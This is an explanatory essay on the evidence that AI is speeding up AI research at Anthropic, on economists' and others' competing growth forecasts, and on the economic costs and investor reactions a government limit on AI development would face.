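Choosing good experiments is especially important in the theory, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested that skill in *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

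This is good evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, since using experiments 2.3 times as efficiently is like having 2.3 times as many chips for them. But eight tasks are a small sample, and they are smaller than a company's most important decisions, such as which design to use for a training run that lasts months.

METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI is speeding up AI research across a whole company, Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it studied internal test results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about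 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project converts this to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. One way to get nearly the same number is to take 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

A 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress would put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Achieving it would take more than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because part of the progress depends on compute.

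The estimate could easily be wrong. The total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and was only 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. The same conversion gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.1 to 2.3 times, or 1.3 times with the other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

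Lifland and colleagues nevertheless changed their forecasts substantially, and all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because much of the data comes from one company. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November, which is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust the model less.

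Anthropic and its evaluators differ somewhat on how much AI has accelerated AI research. The company wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already met this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

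### Code, releases and productivity

Estimates for individual workers vary even more. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive on average. An August update from the AI Futures Project compares this with a METR study that found AI made coding only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubts the higher figure, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

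Anthropic also reported that its contributors were producing about eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the effect on research as a whole. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work can partly replace each other in the way economists usually assume, eight times as much code makes a researcher 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as productive. The result changes little if substitution is somewhat easier or harder. But if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, code output could only have doubled, unless much of the extra code was wasted. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

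Evidence from ordinary software companies suggests that much of the extra code written with AI never reaches users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Poor code may not be the reason. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer did double, and the company did not later reverse a larger share of them.

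If 2.8 times as much coding produces 1.3 times as many releases, coding's weight in the standard formula is about a quarter, not a half (2.8^0.25 ≈ 1.3). With that weight, Anthropic's eightfold increase would make its researchers only about 1.7 times as productive. The comparison is rough because a company that makes its own AI may differ a lot from one that makes phone apps, but it shows how much Kwa's estimate depends on the weight given to coding.

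Faster progress in AI can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that three of four measures of capability improved two to three times as fast for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, while the fourth showed no acceleration. The acceleration came from a new way of training and running models, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI assistance in late 2025. A year or two of fast progress is therefore weak evidence that AI is now driving its own improvement. Continued acceleration without another such change in method would be stronger evidence.

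### Economists who expect modest growth

Most economists expect AI to affect the economy much less than readers might infer from these numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

The economists thought substantial progress in AI was likely. On average, they gave a 47 percent chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI can do five-day coding tasks and run semi-autonomous laboratories. They gave 14 percent to a rapid scenario, in which AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Yet their median forecast for American economic growth was about 2.5 percent a year through 2050, and only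 3.5 percent if the rapid scenario happened.

The economists had several reasons to expect limited gains. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations and data centres take years to build, and people still have to do the work that AI can't. An ageing population and trade wars could also cancel some of the gains. Even so, one extra percentage point of annual growth would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent, with AI causing about half of the drop.

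Official forecasts are more cautious still. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector over the coming decade, according to *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026). If AI added another 0.5 points a year, the paper projects that GDP would be 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is.

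### People who expect explosive growth

The argument for explosive growth is that people are the scarcest input in today's economy. If AI and robots could do every job, the economy could add workers as fast as it builds machines, and those workers could build still more machines. The table compares forecasts from people who expect explosive growth and people who don't. Its last two rows use the range from Epoch AI's GATE model.

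| Forecast | Growth per year | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' median, US | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists' median if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Top of their 80 percent interval for 2050 in that case | 7% | 10 years |
| GATE during automation, low end, world | 6% | 12 years |
| GATE during automation, high end, world | 60% | 1.5 years |

*AI 2040* belongs with the second camp, even though it describes a slowdown. The growth rates in its supplement imply that the stock of compute rises about 10,000-fold in the 2030s, from 200 million H100e to two trillion. Even if chips became 100 times more energy-efficient in that time, they would draw 14 terawatts, about four times the world's current electricity use. The plan assumes an enormous expansion of power stations, factories and robots, but has no full model of it, and its writers say they are not economists.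 Its growth figures are therefore best read as assumptions of the story.

The two camps disagree mainly about the work that AI can't do. Suppose an economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. If AI did half the work at no cost and people moved to the other half, output could at most double. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 3.5 percentage points to annual growth. If AI did 90 percent of the work, output could rise tenfold, which would add about 12 points. In both cases, growth would slow again once people had moved, unless AI became able to do more of the remaining work.

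AI might learn to do a task from the people doing it. Windfall Trust describes a model by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia of MIT in which every task produces data that AI can learn from. Work that resists automation attracts more people and pays well at first, but doing it generates the data that AI eventually uses to automate it. The model can produce runaway growth only because it leaves out a lower limit on AI's errors. It also assumes that AI can use workers' data, which labour protections may prevent.

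The survey doesn't settle the matter. Someone in the second camp could argue that the economists hadn't thought the rapid scenario through, because robots that can do nearly all industrial work faster than people should produce more than 3.5 percent growth. The economists could answer that no rich country has sustained double-digit growth. The survey also closed before most of the 2026 evidence on faster AI research appeared, so the same economists might answer differently now.

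### The price of restraint

RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) estimates how much growth a country would lose by keeping AI under human control. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only makes people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and multiply. Sytsma simulated each economy 1,000 times under different assumptions, covering 2025 to 2045.

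| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean GDP in 2045, compared with an economy without AI | 1.03 | 3.68 |

The result follows largely from the definitions, since the human population limits growth only in Tool World. The size of the gap depends most on how many AI workers a unit of compute can support, and Sytsma, lacking evidence for that number, varied it a thousandfold. Agent World also assumes that AI is safe, that it can fully replace people, and that mass unemployment causes no disruption.

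Even on those generous assumptions, Tool World would be the better choice if its other benefits, such as safety, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Sytsma calls this a relatively modest threshold if the danger is human extinction.

For a planner who is fairly tolerant of risk, Agent World is worth only 23 percent more than Tool World. In a simple extension of the model, where Agent World also carries some chance of an immediate catastrophe that destroys everything, this planner would refuse it if that chance exceeded about 10 percent. More cautious planners in the model would refuse it at any chance of catastrophe, because they treat the loss of all output as infinitely bad. The calculation counts nothing after 2045, when both the growth and the lives at stake could be much greater.

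Delaying AI also has an economic cost. Sytsma's median estimate is that getting AI agents that can multiply one month sooner is worth about 5 percent of a year's GDP, so a two-year delay would cost more than a year's GDP. A plan like *AI 2040* should cost less per month, because it allows AI agents up to the level of top human experts and delays only more capable ones.

### What investors would do

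No government has yet imposed a lasting limit on AI development, so most claims about how investors would react are conjecture. The closest test was the US government's letter in June 2026, which took two of Anthropic's models offline for 18 days. The company's revenue grew more slowly in the following quarter than in the one before, when it had doubled. Mowshowitz attributes this to disappointing models, concerns about data retention, strong competition and perhaps the season, and doesn't mention the letter. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had a similarly limited effect. The company had warned that it could lose billions of dollars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, but its total revenue kept rising.

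A lasting limit would hurt share prices more, because today's prices depend on years of future growth. If investors discount future profits at 12 percent a year, delaying all of those profits by two years would cut a company's value by about 20 percent. But the company would still have to pay its bills during the delay. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic would lose 70 to 81 percent of its fair value if its gross margin fell below 35 percent, from about 44 percent in the second quarter. The margin could fall that far if Anthropic had to pay for compute it could not use profitably.

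Data centre owners would bear some of the loss instead. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

The number of data centres stranded by a slowdown would depend on the rule. Under a limit on capabilities, companies could keep using their chips to serve customers. A cap on new compute would hurt Nvidia and data-centre builders, but it could make existing chips more valuable, so the companies that own them might support it. Moving nearly all chips to other countries, as *AI 2040* proposes, would leave many data centres empty. Idle equipment also loses value quickly. If it depreciates by 15 percent a year, as Sytsma assumes for computing equipment, the $755 billion that five companies are investing in 2026 would lose about $113 billion in value in its first year.

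Owners would ask for compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but courts seldom require payment when a regulation only makes property less valuable. In 2010 Germany extended the working lives of its nuclear power stations, and a year later it decided to close them early. Its constitutional court ruled that the owners deserved compensation for some of their losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. A government that gave clear warning of future limits on AI would have a better case for not paying, though companies might respond by building as much as they could before the limits took effect.

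Idle chips could also help a covert project. Companies that could no longer use their chips would want to sell them, and cheap second-hand hardware would appeal to a state whose secret project had no paying customers. Paying owners to hand over or destroy surplus chips might therefore be worth the money even if no court required the payment.

Pressure to relax the rules would also come from outside the industry. If the projected $1.09 trillion of spending in 2027 fell by half, the direct loss of demand would equal about 1.6 percent of US GDP. American output would fall by less because many of the chips are imported, but workers who build data centres would still lose their jobs quickly.

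A limit on AI would also hurt the federal budget. Dynan and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.5 points of annual productivity growth would reduce federal debt after 30 years by 39 percentage points, from a projected 175 percent of GDP. They warn that much of this reduction might not happen, because it depends on Congress letting spending fall as a share of GDP. Still, a government that had already counted on the money would find it harder to keep the limit in place.

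Shareholders may have less influence than other interested parties, at least at Anthropic, where the founders keep just over half of the votes on shareholder matters and a separate trust can appoint most of the board. But competition can push a company the same way investors would. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. A rule that bound every American company would remove the fear of losing to an American rival, but not to a foreign one.
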